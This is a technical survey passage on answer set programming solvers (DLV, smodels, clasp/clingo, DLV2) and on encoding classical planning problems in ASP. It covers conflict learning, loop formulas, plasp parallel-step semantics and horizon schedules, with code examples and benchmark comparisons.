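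Leone and colleagues measured the effect on a colouring problem. The program has to colour each link between 13 nodes red or blue so that no three nodes have only red links between them and no five have only blue ones. When the encoding gave "node" as the domain of each variable, lparse produced 373,737 ground rules. Nearly all of them came from substituting every combination of nodes into the two constraints (13³ + 13⁵ = 373,490). DLV produced 1,651 rules: 286 for the groups of three, 1,287 for the groups of five, and 78 for the links. When the encoding used "link" as the domain instead, lparse produced 1,820. A programmer who knew about the problem could therefore get most of the benefit by hand.

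For programs without disjunction or circular negation, DLV's grounder computes the only answer set by itself and no search takes place. For other programs, the model generator searches for candidates much as smodels does, and the model checker then tests whether each candidate is minimal. Consider these two rules:

```
a ; b.
a :- b.
```

The set {a, b} satisfies both, but so does the smaller set {a}, so the checker rejects {a, b} and accepts {a}. Searching for a smaller set can take exponential time, so DLV does it only for the parts of the program in which atoms from the same head depend on each other in a circle. Elsewhere, a polynomial-time check is enough. GnT, a rival system, handled disjunction by calling smodels twice, first to produce a candidate and then to look for a smaller set.

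DLV's *weak constraints* penalize answer sets that violate them but don't rule them out. For example, `:~ late(P). [3:1]` adds a penalty of 3 at priority level 1 for every late parcel. DLV first finds the lowest possible penalty and then lists the answer sets that have it.

DLV also has front ends that handle the translation for special tasks. One, DLV-K, does planning with incomplete knowledge, and another does diagnosis. In an example from Leone and colleagues, computer *a* in a network cannot reach computer *e*, and the diagnosis front end returns the three smallest explanations: *e* is down, *b* and *f* are both down, or *c*, *d* and *f* are all down.

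### Loop formulas and SAT solvers

Solvers for propositional satisfiability (SAT) look for a truth assignment that satisfies a logical formula. They improved quickly around 2000, and two systems, ASSAT and cmodels, made use of this by translating logic programs into formulas.

The first step of the translation is the *completion*, which requires each atom to be true exactly when at least one of its rules has a true body. For `p :- q` and `q :- p`, the completion is "p if and only if q", which still allows the unfounded set {p, q}.

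A *loop formula* rules out such a set. It requires that if any atom in a circularly dependent set is true, some rule supports the set from outside. Suppose the program also contains `p :- key`. The loop formula for {p, q} is then "if p or q is true, key is true". Without that rule, nothing supports the loop from outside, and the formula makes both atoms false. *A Translational Approach to Constraint Answer Set Solving* (2010) restates the general result that the answer sets of a program are exactly the models of its completion that satisfy all its loop formulas.

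There can be too many loop formulas to write down in advance. If an encoding derives which rooms a robot can reach, and doors connect each of 20 rooms to every other, then any group of two or more rooms forms a loop, for a total of 1,048,555 loops. *Heuristics in Conflict Resolution* (2010) cites a result by Lifschitz and Razborov that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the number of loop formulas cannot be reduced significantly in the worst case. A translation can avoid loop formulas by adding new atoms. In one that Simons describes, the new atoms give each original atom a number, and an atom may be supported only by atoms with lower numbers.

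ASSAT instead adds loop formulas only as it needs them:

1. Give the completion to a SAT solver. If it has no model, the program has no answer set.
2. If the model is an answer set, return it.
3. Otherwise, find loops whose formulas the model violates, add these formulas, and call the SAT solver again.

This works well for finding one answer set. Leone and colleagues were less sure that it works well for listing many, because each answer set already found needs an additional formula to exclude it. The first version of cmodels accepted only *tight* programs, which have no loops of this kind, and a later version used ASSAT's method for all programs without disjunction.

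Many planning programs are tight because the fluents at one time step depend only on the step before. A SAT solver can therefore find the plans from the program's completion alone. Static laws can make a program non-tight. For example, under a law that a machine has power if it is connected to a machine with power, two connected machines can appear to power each other, so the encoding also needs loop formulas.

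### clasp and clingo

Clasp, the solver inside clingo, uses the methods of SAT solvers without passing the program to one. Gebser, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Conflict-Driven Answer Set Solving*. Clasp represents the program as *nogoods*, which are partial assignments that no answer set may contain. The constraint `:- motor, lamp` is already a nogood because it forbids motor and lamp from both being true.

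For a rule such as `a :- b, not c`, clasp introduces a variable B for the body. The following nogoods tie B to its parts and a to B:

| Forbidden combination | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B false, b true, c false | The body holds if its parts do |
| B true, b false | The body needs b |
| B true, c true | The body needs c to be false |
| B true, a false | If the body holds, so does the head |
| a true, B false | The atom a needs a rule (here the only one) |

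In clasp, a single operation, *unit propagation*, covers all four of smodels's inference rules. Whenever all but one of the assignments in a nogood hold, the remaining one cannot hold. During the search, clasp also looks for unfounded sets and adds the corresponding loop formulas as nogoods.

A small program illustrates what clasp does after a contradiction. A delivery robot decides whether to work at night, whether to wrap the parcel, and whether to use a drone or a copter. Both fly, and flying needs the motor. Flying at night also needs the lamp, but the battery cannot power the motor and the lamp together.

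```
{ night ; wrap ; drone ; copter }.
fly   :- drone.
fly   :- copter.
motor :- fly.
lamp  :- fly, night.
:- motor, lamp.
```

Suppose that clasp starts by choosing night, wrap and drone, in that order. Each choice opens a new level, and consequences belong to the level at which they follow. (The trace leaves out the variables for bodies.)

| Level | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | night is true | choice |
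| 2 | wrap is true | choice |
| 3 | drone is true | choice |
| 3 | fly is true | `fly :- drone` |
| 3 | motor is true | `motor :- fly` |
| 3 | lamp is true | `lamp :- fly, night` |
| 3 | contradiction | `:- motor, lamp` |

Clasp starts from the violated nogood {motor, lamp} and works backward. It replaces lamp with its reasons, which gives {motor, fly, night}. Replacing motor with its reason gives {fly, night}. Only one atom in this set, fly, belongs to level 3, so the analysis stops. Fly is the *first unique implication point*, which *Conflict Generalisation in ASP* (2020) describes as the point nearest the contradiction that lies on every path to it from the last choice.

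clasp learns the nogood that fly and night cannot both be true. Since night was assigned at level 1, clasp *backjumps* to level 1 and discards the choice about wrapping, which did not contribute to the contradiction. Night is still true, so fly must be false, and so must drone, copter, motor and lamp. Only wrap is undecided, and either value gives an answer set.

If clasp had gone back to the choice of drone, it would have learned only that drones cannot fly at night. The nogood about fly also excludes the copter, which clasp has not tried yet. Clasp can use this nogood for the rest of the search without losing any answer sets, because the nogood follows from the program. If a contradiction does not depend on any choice, no answer sets are left to find.

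Smodels would avoid this contradiction. At the start, its lookahead would test lamp and find that lamp requires fly and night, that fly requires the motor, and that the constraint is then violated. It would make lamp false, and once it chose night, fly would have to be false too. But lookahead has to test many atoms before every choice, whereas clasp analyses only the contradictions it reaches.

Learned nogoods take up memory and slow down propagation, so clasp regularly deletes those that have not been useful. It also *restarts* after a certain number of contradictions. It drops all its choices and begins again, but keeps the learned nogoods and gives priority to atoms involved in recent contradictions. Restarting lets the solver abandon its first few choices if they were bad.

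Clingo combines clasp with the grounder gringo. KU Leuven's *Logic Programming Systems* lists claspD as the extension for disjunctive programs, which later versions of clasp also handle. Clingo can also connect other reasoning methods to the search. *How to build your own ASP-based system?!* (2020) explains that an added module can check a partial assignment against, for example, timing constraints and record a nogood when they conflict. This helps with agents whose actions vary in duration, because the program no longer needs an atom for each possible starting time. Clingo also supports multi-shot solving, which lets a planner extend the horizon without starting again.

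### DLV2 and WASP

The group behind DLV has replaced it with DLV2, which combines a new grounder, I-DLV, with the solver WASP. WASP learns nogoods from contradictions, as clingo's solver, clasp, does. The search methods of DLV2 and clingo are therefore much closer than those of the first DLV and smodels were, and the choice between them depends more on the grounder and on extra features.

Both WASP and clasp offer a second way to optimise. The solver first searches for a solution that satisfies every preference. If there is none, it identifies a small group of preferences that cannot all be satisfied together, allows one of them to be violated, and tries again. This often works well when the best solution violates only a few of many preferences. The older method finds a solution and then looks for better ones, so an interrupted search usually leaves a usable solution.

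### What the published comparisons show

Simons compared smodels with three SAT solvers on 450 MHz computers, shuffling each problem and running it ten times. The SAT solver satz searched less than smodels on random formulas with 150 to 400 atoms. smodels was clearly better on Hamiltonian cycles because it could use a short recursive definition of reachability, while the simpler SAT encoding needed n² atoms and about n³ clauses for n vertices. On packing 16 items into bins, the integer programming system lp_solve took about 0.01 seconds per problem, and smodels had trouble when the items only just fitted. Simons, Niemelä and Soininen (2002) later published a journal article on smodels under the same title as Simons's thesis.

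Leone and colleagues tested the May 2003 release of DLV against smodels, ASSAT and GnT, with limits of two hours and 256 MB of memory. The table gives the largest size each system solved or, for colouring, the number of instances solved. The other three systems used lparse as the grounder, and their colouring results are for the better choice of domain.

| Problem | DLV | smodels | ASSAT | GnT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
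| Reachability (nodes) | 10,000 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Hamiltonian path (nodes) | 105 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Colouring (of 33 instances) | 28 | 20 | 33 | 28 |
| Quantified formulas, second set (variables) | 1,200 | – | – | 40 |
| Strategic companies (companies) | 170 | – | – | 160 |

The last two problems are Σ2P-complete, so smodels and ASSAT could not be tested on them. DLV's developers ran these tests themselves and warn that the results depend on the problems and encodings. ASSAT's developers had reported quite different results on Hamiltonian paths, a difference that Leone and colleagues attribute mainly to the encoding.

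A planning puzzle in the same tests shows how easily one can blame the solver for a problem caused by the grounder. In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper has to push boxes to their storage places. On the first puzzle, smodels and ASSAT both failed with lparse as the grounder. With DLV's grounder, smodels took 23.78 seconds and ASSAT 6.36, while DLV itself took 15.41. ASSAT became the fastest of the three with no change to its search method.

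Gebser and colleagues reported in 2007 that clasp was competitive with the best solvers of the time, and their system description, *clasp*, evaluated the solver's features separately. Clasp then won first place at the 2009 ASP competition, part of a series that began in Potsdam in 2006–2007. *The Third Open Answer Set Programming Competition* (2012) describes two tracks. In one, teams could write their own encodings in any declarative language, so a good result could come from a clever encoding. The other track fixed the encodings, which made it a fairer test of the solvers.

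The 2014 competition mainly repeated the 2013 solver track with the same solvers, according to *The Design of the Fifth Answer Set Programming Competition* (2014), so it does not count as independent confirmation from new systems. *The Seventh Answer Set Programming Competition* (2019) reports that the 2017 event had separate categories for one processor and for several. I-DLV+MS won the single-processor category. It grounded each problem with I-DLV and then used machine learning to select a solver for it. Its win is good evidence that no single solver was best on every problem.

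### Which system to use in 2026

Clingo and DLV2 are the realistic candidates for new work. The competition results are too old to establish which is faster in 2026, and the tests from 2000 and 2003 are only of historical interest. Smodels now matters mostly for its ideas and its file format for ground programs, which clasp can still read. The original DLV is mainly useful for repeating older experiments, especially those with DLV-K, which is built into it.

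Clingo is a good first choice for normal programs with choice rules, which are enough to express most planning problems and games with small payoff tables. Son and colleagues use its input language in their survey of planning, so published encodings are easy to reuse. It is also the natural choice for an agent that repeatedly solves slightly changed versions of a problem.

If a program has a lot of data and recursive rules but few choices, grounding takes most of the time, and DLV2 is worth testing. DLV2 and clingo both accept most of the standard language ASP-Core-2, so the same encoding can often run on both. The programmer should time grounding and search separately, on instances of the size that the agent will face. If grounding takes 50 of 60 seconds, a solver that searches ten times as fast saves only nine seconds.

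Disjunctive programs, which conformant planning and many Boolean games require, run on both DLV and clingo. Solving time depends heavily on the minimality check, so it helps to write everything outside the "for every reply" part without disjunction. For a tight program, a SAT solver is a reasonable alternative if the agent already uses one. If the hard part is sums over large numbers, as in Simons's packing problems, an integer programming solver is likely to be better.

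Old encodings need checking before they run on a new system, because some changes in meaning produce no error message. Smodels treated the first of several minimisation statements as the most important. Clingo adds them together unless they have different priority levels, so an encoding that once put safety before speed may now accept less safety for more speed. DLV's old weak constraint `:~ late(P). [3:1]` added a penalty of 3 for each late parcel. Its modern form is `:~ late(P). [3@1, P]`, and leaving out the final P makes the solver undercount the penalties, as it does in a minimisation statement.

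## Encoding a plan for one agent that knows the starting state

In the simplest planning problems, a single agent knows the complete starting state and makes no observations while it acts. For these problems, Son and colleagues give a *direct encoding*, which turns each law of the domain into a rule and adds a few rules that are the same for every domain.

### The direct encoding, rule by rule

The example is again the suitcase with two latches, but with a harder start in which both latches are down and the agent holds no key. The encoding uses three main predicates. `holds(F,T)` means that fluent F is true at time T, `occ(A,T)` means that action A occurs at time T, and `possible(A,T)` means that the agent could perform A at time T. `neg` marks a false fluent, as in `holds(neg(up(1)),0)`.

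**Initial facts.** The program lists the times, fluents and actions, and then describes the starting state.

```
time(0..n).   latch(1..2).
fluent(locked).
fluent(up(L))       :- latch(L).
fluent(has_key(L))  :- latch(L).
action(get_key(L))  :- latch(L).
action(open(L))     :- latch(L).
action(close(L))    :- latch(L).

holds(locked,0).
holds(neg(up(L)),0)      :- latch(L).
holds(neg(has_key(L)),0) :- latch(L).
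```

Every fluent needs a value at time 0. If the programmer forgets one, the solver reports no error, but the fluent is neither true nor false, and rules that depend on it do not apply.

**Executability.** Opening a latch requires its key, and the other actions are always possible. A constraint discards candidates in which an impossible action occurs.

```
possible(open(L),T)    :- time(T), holds(has_key(L),T).
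possible(close(L),T)   :- time(T), latch(L).
possible(get_key(L),T) :- time(T), latch(L).
:- occ(A,T), not possible(A,T).
```

The second and third rules are easy to forget. In the action language that Son and colleagues use, an action without an executability law is always possible, but the program never allows an action that has no `possible` rule. Without the rule for `get_key`, the program finds no plan of any length for the suitcase problem.

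**Effects.** The direct effects of an action at time T hold at time T+1. If an effect depends on a condition, the condition goes into the body of the rule for that effect.

```
holds(up(L),T+1)      :- occ(open(L),T).
holds(neg(up(L)),T+1) :- occ(close(L),T).
holds(has_key(L),T+1) :- occ(get_key(L),T).
```

**Static causal laws.** These relate fluents at the same time, so T is the same in the head and the body.

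```
holds(locked,T)      :- holds(neg(up(L)),T).
holds(neg(locked),T) :- holds(up(1),T), holds(up(2),T).
```

**Action choice.** Exactly one action occurs at each time before the horizon.

```
1 { occ(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T), T < n.
```

Inertia means that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Two rules express this for all fluents, so the programmer does not have to list which ones each action leaves unchanged.

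```
holds(F,T+1)      :- fluent(F), time(T), T < n,
                     holds(F,T), not holds(neg(F),T+1).
holds(neg(F),T+1) :- fluent(F), time(T), T < n,
                     holds(neg(F),T), not holds(F,T+1).
:- fluent(F), holds(F,T), holds(neg(F),T).
```

The solver treats `holds(up(1),3)` and `holds(neg(up(1)),3)` as two unrelated atoms, so the last line has to forbid their both being true.

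**Goal test.** A final constraint discards every candidate in which the suitcase is still locked at the horizon.

```
:- not holds(neg(locked),n).
```

### Plans for the suitcase

The command `clingo suitcase.lp -c n=3 0` sets the horizon to 3 and lists all answer sets. There are none, because the agent has to fetch two keys and open two latches. With a horizon of 4, six answer sets remain out of 6⁴ = 1,296 possible action sequences. Each key must come before its latch, and two such pairs can interleave in 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 ways. One of the six plans looks like this:

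| Time | True fluents | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | locked | get_key(1) |
| 1 | locked, has_key(1) | open(1) |
| 2 | locked, has_key(1), up(1) | get_key(2) |
| 3 | locked, has_key(1), up(1), has_key(2) | open(2) |
| 4 | has_key(1), up(1), has_key(2), up(2) | |

Inertia keeps `locked` true until time 3. At time 4, the static law derives `neg(locked)`, which blocks the inertia rule.

Two steps are enough if actions may run in parallel. Replacing the choice rule with `{ occ(A,T) : action(A) } :- time(T), T < n.` lets the agent fetch both keys at time 0 and open both latches at time 1. At a horizon of 2, this program has 16 answer sets because at time 0 the agent may also close latches that are already down, and at time 1 it may also fetch keys it already holds. Adding a statement that minimises the number of actions leaves only the four-action plan.

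### Why answer sets correspond to plans

Son and colleagues state the correspondence as a theorem. It assumes a *consistent* domain, in which every action that is possible in a state leads to at least one next state, and a starting description that is itself a state. A sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ is then a course of events that reaches the goal if and only if the program has an answer set M such that

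- M contains occ(aᵢ, i) for every i from 0 to n−1, and
- sᵢ is the set of all f for which M contains holds(f, i), for every i from 0 to n.

The choice rule and the executability constraint ensure that one possible action occurs at each step, and the goal constraint ensures that the last state satisfies the goal. It is harder to show that each state follows correctly from the one before. As the first section explained, s′ is a possible next state after action a in state s when s′ = Cl(E(a, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′)). The program computes the right-hand side of this equation.

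Suppose that a candidate answer set M describes state s at time T and state s′ at time T+1. The inertia rules are the only rules here with default negation about the next state. Forming the reduct deletes an inertia rule if M gives the fluent the opposite value at T+1, and otherwise leaves "if F held at T, F holds at T+1". The remaining inertia rules therefore derive s ∩ s′, the values that s and s′ share. The effect rules derive E(a, s), and the static laws add whatever follows from these values. The smallest model of the reduct contains Cl(E(a, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′)) at time T+1, and M can be an answer set only if this equals s′.

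Each plan of length n has exactly one answer set in a deterministic domain, but it can have several when the domain is nondeterministic, with one for each successful course of events. In a nondeterministic domain, the theorem therefore guarantees only an optimistic plan, one that can succeed but may fail, such as turning on the plant in the first section and hoping that pump 1 runs.

Static laws can safely refer to each other because answer sets exclude circular support. In a tutorial example from Son, Pontelli and Balduccini (2017), in *Logic Programming*, an action makes f true, one static law makes g true if h is true, and another makes h true if g is true. All three fluents start false. A plain translation into constraints also allows a next state in which g and h become true without a cause, but the ASP encoding does not.

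### The plasp fact format

Most planning benchmarks come in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input format for planners. Plasp, developed mainly at the University of Potsdam, translates PDDL into ASP facts. A fixed set of rules, the *meta-encoding*, then works for every domain. Dimopoulos, Gebser and colleagues (2018), in *plasp 3*, describe its third version, in which a fluent is a variable that may have more than two values. An action that needs x1 = 0 and sets x1 and x2 to 1 looks like this:

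```
fluent(x1).  value(x1,0).  value(x1,1).  init(x1,0).
fluent(x2).  value(x2,0).  value(x2,1).  init(x2,0).
action(a1).
prec(a1,x1,0).  post(a1,x1,1).  post(a1,x2,1).
goal(x2,1).
```

The meta-encoding differs from the direct encoding in that it guesses both the actions and the next state, then checks that they match:

```
holds(F,U,0) :- init(F,U).

#program check(t).
:- query(t), goal(F,U), not holds(F,U,t).

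#program step(t).
{ holds(F,U,t) : value(F,U) } = 1 :- fluent(F).
{ occurs(A,t) } :- action(A).
:- post(A,F,U), occurs(A,t), not holds(F,U,t).
:- not holds(F,U,t-1), holds(F,U,t),
   not occurs(A,t) : post(A,F,U).
```

The last constraint expresses inertia by discarding any candidate in which a variable changes to a value that no chosen action sets. For plans with one action at a time, one more constraint requires each action's preconditions to hold at t−1, and another forbids two actions in the same step.

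The two encodings also number actions differently. In the direct encoding, the first action occurs at time 0 and its effects hold at time 1. In plasp, both the first action and its effects belong to step 1. A constraint copied from one encoding to the other can therefore be off by one step, which usually causes missing plans rather than an error message.

### Finding the horizon

The programmer rarely knows a plan's length in advance. The obvious method is to try lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on until the solver finds an answer set, which also yields the shortest plan. If the goal is unreachable, the search goes on forever unless the programmer can supply an upper limit.

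Starting again at each length repeats a lot of work. For the four-disk Towers of Hanoi, trying every horizon up to 15 grounds 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 copies of the rules for a step, although the final program contains only 15. Multi-shot solving avoids this by dividing the program into parts, as in the plasp encoding above:

1. Ground the starting state and `check(0)`, set `query(0)` to true, and solve.
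2. If there is no answer set, ground only `step(1)` and `check(1)`.
3. Set `query(0)` to false and `query(1)` to true, so that only the new goal test applies, and solve again.
4. Continue with 2, 3 and so on.

Clingo also keeps constraints that it learned at earlier lengths. *Cplus2ASP* (2026) describes a translator from the action language C+ to ASP that uses the same division into a part that accumulates and a goal test that applies at only one length.

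Some planners skip lengths to save time, which is risky if every step must contain an action. Suppose that the programmer adds three sensible constraints to the suitcase program:

```
:- occ(close(L),T).
:- occ(get_key(L),T), holds(has_key(L),T).
:- occ(open(L),T), holds(up(L),T).
```

At a horizon of 5, the original program has 100 plans, each with one pointless action, and the constraints rule out all of them. Since only four useful actions exist and the choice rule requires one at each step, the program now has a plan only at a horizon of 4. A planner that tries horizons of 0, 5, 10 and so on will never find it. Changing the choice rule to `{ occ(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T), T < n.` fixes this by allowing idle steps. The program then has 30 answer sets at a horizon of 5, because the idle step can go in any of five places in each of the six plans.

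With idle steps allowed, a planner can also work on several lengths at once. Plasp borrows two schedules for doing this from planners based on SAT solvers. They exploit a common pattern in solving times. Proving that no plan exists gets harder as the length approaches the shortest plan, while plans slightly longer than the shortest are often easy to find. In an example from Dimopoulos and colleagues, the times are as follows:

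| Length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan exists | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Time units | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 13 | 4 | 2 |

*Schedule S* tries each length in turn and takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 13 = 46 units to find the plan of length 5.

*Schedule A* divides its time equally among a fixed number of lengths, here five, starting with lengths 0 to 4. After two units each, lengths 0 and 1 are finished, and 5 and 6 replace them. After two more units each, length 2 is finished, and 7 replaces it. After four more units each, length 7 yields a plan. The total is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 units, and the planner never finishes the hard proof at length 4.

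*Schedule B* gives longer lengths less time. If the shortest unfinished length has had t units of time, the length i steps longer has had t·γⁱ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, length 8 has had 6 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 2 units by the time length 3 has had 6, which is enough to find a plan. The total is 38 units.

Schedules A and B save time but often return longer plans. Dimopoulos and colleagues also tested the schedules on 120 planning instances from ASP competitions, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. S solved 49, the best version of A solved 65, and the best version of B solved 66. B's plans averaged about 35 states, compared with slightly more than 20 for S. If each step takes time or uses fuel, it may be worth using B to find a plan quickly and then looking for shorter ones.

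### Several actions in one step

Allowing parallel actions shortens the horizon, which reduces the size of the ground program. However, simply removing the limit of one action per step can make the encoding accept invalid plans. Suppose a robot has two grippers and a hammer lies on a bench. Grabbing the hammer with either gripper requires it to be on the bench and removes it from there. If the robot grabs it with both grippers in one step, both preconditions hold and the effects do not contradict each other, so the direct encoding accepts a plan in which each gripper holds the same hammer.

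Plasp avoids this by accepting a set of actions only if the agent could also perform them one after another. It offers three versions of this condition, all of which forbid actions in the same step from setting a variable to different values.

- In a *∀-step*, the actions work in every order.
- In an *∃-step*, they work in at least one order, and all their preconditions hold before the step.
- In a *relaxed ∃-step*, they work in at least one order, and one action may establish the precondition of another.

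Dimopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions and five variables that all start at 0. The goal is x4 = 1 and x5 = 1.

| Action | Needs | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| a2 | x3 = 0 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1 |
| a3 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | x4 = 1 |
| a4 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | x5 = 1 |

If the agent performs one action at a time, the plan takes four steps. It must perform a1 before a2 because a2 changes x1 and makes a1 impossible, but a3 and a4 can come in either order. With ∀-steps, a3 and a4 can share a step but a1 and a2 cannot, so the plan is {a1}, {a2}, {a3, a4}. With ∃-steps, a1 and a2 can share a step because the order a1, a2 works, so the plan is {a1, a2}, {a3, a4}. With relaxed ∃-steps, all four actions fit into one step because a1 and a2 can establish the preconditions of a3 and a4.

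The two-step suitcase plan consists of ∀-steps. A single relaxed ∃-step would unlock the suitcase, because fetching a key can establish the precondition for opening its latch within the same step.

To check that a suitable order exists, plasp uses the rule against circular support. An action counts as safe if it is absent from the step, or once every other action whose precondition it would destroy is safe. In the condensed version below, `spoils(A,B)` means that A would destroy a precondition of B:

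```
spoils(A,B) :- prec(B,F,W), post(A,F,U), U != W, A != B.

#program step(t).
safe(A,t) :- action(A), not occurs(A,t).
safe(A,t) :- action(A), safe(B,t) : spoils(A,B).
:- occurs(A,t), not safe(A,t).
```

In the example, a1 is safe immediately and a2 becomes safe after it. In the hammer example, each grab can become safe only after the other, so neither does, and the constraint discards the candidate.

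These rules refer to pairs of actions, so a domain with 5,000 actions can have up to 25 million relevant pairs at each step. ∀-steps allow less parallelism but need only constraints on individual actions and variables. Plasp can also find a plan without the ordering check, then test whether the actions within each step can be put in order. If they cannot, it switches to ∀-steps. In many standard domains, actions never block each other in a cycle, so the first plan is usually valid.

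### Search hints and domain knowledge

An ASP solver treats actions and fluents alike and ignores the order of time steps. *Domain-specific Heuristics in Answer Set Programming* (Gebser, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way for programmers to influence which atom the solver decides next. Of the four basic modifiers, `init` gives an atom's score an initial bonus that fades, `factor` multiplies the score, `level` makes the solver decide some atoms before others, and `sign` sets the truth value to try first. Two more modifiers, `true` and `false`, combine a level with a sign.

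In the current syntax, their planning hint takes two lines:

```
#heuristic holds(F,T) : holds(F,T+1). [n-T,true]
#heuristic holds(F,T) : fluent(F), time(T), T < n,
                          not holds(F,T+1). [n-T,false]
```

If latch 2 has to be up at time 4, the solver first tries to have it up at time 3, then at time 2, and so on. The solver thus tries to reach each part of the goal as early as possible, and inertia then preserves it. Son and colleagues report that the hint made solving up to two orders of magnitude faster on problems that have a plan. The speedup does not apply to lengths for which no plan exists, because the solver then has to rule out every possibility in whatever order.

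Hints do not change the set of answer sets, so a bad one can only slow the solver down. Because the slowdown can be large, programmers should test hints on their own domain. In the 2013 tests, multiplying the scores of actions by 4 cut the total time to 78% of the baseline in a labyrinth puzzle but raised it to 120% in Sokoban. Doubling the scores of fluents cut the time to 55% in the Towers of Hanoi but raised it to 116% in Sokoban.

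Hints that depend on the current assignment also enlarge the ground program. *Combining Answer Set Programming and Domain Heuristics for Solving Hard Industrial Problems* (2016) reports that grounding with such hints took up to four minutes and produced ground programs of up to 2 GB.

Domain knowledge is stronger than a hint because it removes candidates altogether. The three constraints against pointless actions in the suitcase program are an example. Son, Baral and colleagues (2002), in *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning*, distinguish three kinds of such knowledge and add each with a small number of rules, leaving the planner itself unchanged:

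- *Temporal* knowledge restricts how the state may develop, for example "never put a block on a stack that will have to come apart".
- *Procedural* knowledge is a partly specified program. "Fetch all the keys, then open all the latches" leaves four of the six suitcase plans.
- *Hierarchical* knowledge breaks a task into subtasks and restricts their order.

A wrong constraint can remove every plan, so these additions are the first thing to delete when a problem unexpectedly has none.

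Clingo can also learn constraints of this kind. In the blocks world, it might learn that if a is on b and b is on c at time 2, b is still on c at time 4, because the robot needs two actions to move a out of the way. The same holds at any other time, but the solver learns it only for times 2 and 4. *On the generalization of learned constraints for ASP solving in temporal domains* (Romero, Schaub and Strauch, 2024) shows when a learned constraint is valid at every time step. Most planning encodings meet its conditions after small changes, such as allowing idle steps and keeping the starting state out of the grounding. If the starting state is included, the solver may learn that b is on c at time 2 only because it started there, and applying this to all times would rule out every plan.

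The benefit so far is small. In 1,645 runs on PDDL problems with a fixed plan length, adding the best 1,000 constraints reduced timeouts from 133 to 116. These figures exclude the preliminary runs, of up to ten minutes per problem, that produced the constraints. When Romero and colleagues collected constraints during multi-shot solving instead, they found no clear gain.

### Plasp against specialised planners

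Dimopoulos and colleagues compared plasp with Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner at the time, on problems from the International Planning Competition. Each run was limited to 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory. They also tested plasp with and without preprocessing by Fast Downward, a heuristic-search planner whose first stage simplifies and grounds the problem.

The table gives the number of problems solved. The columns cover different sets of problems, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

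| Planner | No preprocessing (of 76) | With Fast Downward (of 136) |
|---|---|---|
| plasp, schedule S, ∀-steps | 36 | 115 |
| plasp, schedule A, ∀-steps | 50 | 131 |
| plasp, schedule B, ∀-steps | 52 | 133 |
| plasp, schedule B, one action per step | 52 | 95 |
| plasp, schedule B, ∃-steps | 61 | 121 |
| plasp, schedule B, relaxed ∃-steps | 57 | 113 |
| plasp, schedule B, ∀-steps, search hint | 68 | 136 |
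| plasp, schedule B, order checked afterwards, search hint | 69 | 136 |
| Madagascar | 76 | 136 |

The search hint and the choice of schedule both help in each column. The best kind of parallel step depends on the domain. Relaxed ∃-steps give the shortest horizons but solve fewer problems than ordinary ∃-steps, because checking the order adds more work than the shorter horizon removes.

Preprocessing makes the largest difference. On the 136 problems in the last column, plasp's best configuration solved only 58 without preprocessing by Fast Downward. In a blocks world with 20 blocks, a plain translation has 20 true-or-false fluents for the position of block 1, one for the table and one for each other block. Fast Downward can replace them with one variable that has 20 values. It can also identify facts that exclude each other, such as two blocks both being directly on a third. Otherwise, the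 solver would have to work out these exclusions from the actions.

Both sets contain only problems that some earlier plasp configuration could solve, which favours plasp. A fairer test used all 1,067 problems from an earlier evaluation of SAT planning. Madagascar solved 853 and plasp's best configuration solved 756, with average times of 204 and 327 seconds. Madagascar solved more problems in 15 of the 37 domains, plasp solved more in seven, and they tied in 15. Plasp solved 93 blocks world problems to Madagascar's 61, but none of the 20 parking problems, of which Madagascar solved 19. Dimopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the differences to grounding and to how each planner implements its search hints. In *Discovering and Proving Invariants in Answer Set Programming and Planning*, Lühne (2019) still described matching Madagascar as a goal for future work.

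These results are from 2018, and no comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an ASP planner. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (2026) tests SAT-based planners, Madagascar, Fast Downward and planners that search without grounding. In optimal planning, even its weakest SAT-based method beat the best search method that avoids grounding. This is encouraging for solver-based planning in general, but it is not evidence about ASP, because the new SAT encoding grounds only part of the problem, while current ASP planners ground all of it. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) presents a planner that can introduce new objects, and describes classical planners as typically faster on ordinary planning problems.

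A specialised planner is therefore the better choice if the problem fits into PDDL and the agent only needs a plan, especially if the problem has thousands of actions or requires long plans. Planners based on heuristic search can also guarantee that a plan is the cheapest of any length, whereas a minimisation statement in ASP finds the cheapest plan only within the horizon. If a flight takes one step and costs 500, and a bus journey takes three steps and costs 60, a program with a horizon of 1 returns the flight as optimal.

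Handling numbers is another weakness of ASP planning. An action that adds 1 to a counter between 1 and 100 needs 99 separate effect laws in the basic action language. In older tests that Son, Pontelli and Balduccini present, an ASP planner took about 229 seconds to solve a problem of pouring water between three barrels, while a constraint-based planner that handled numbers directly took 0.65 seconds.

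### What static laws and extra constraints offer

ASP is more attractive when the domain has many indirect effects. PDDL has rules for derived facts, but planners usually require that these rules contain no circular dependencies among fluents. Static causal laws in ASP have no such restriction. In a network of machines that pass power to each other, two laws cover any layout, including loops:

```
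holds(power(X),T) :- holds(switched_on(X),T), source(X).
holds(power(Y),T) :- holds(power(X),T),
                     holds(connected(X,Y),T).
```

If the agent cuts a cable, every machine that depended on it loses power, even if some of those machines are still connected to each other in a loop. For this to work, the programmer has to exempt `power` from inertia and add a default rule such as `holds(neg(power(X)),T) :- machine(X), time(T), not holds(power(X),T).` If `power` stays in the list of ordinary fluents, the inertia rule keeps the machines powered after the cut.

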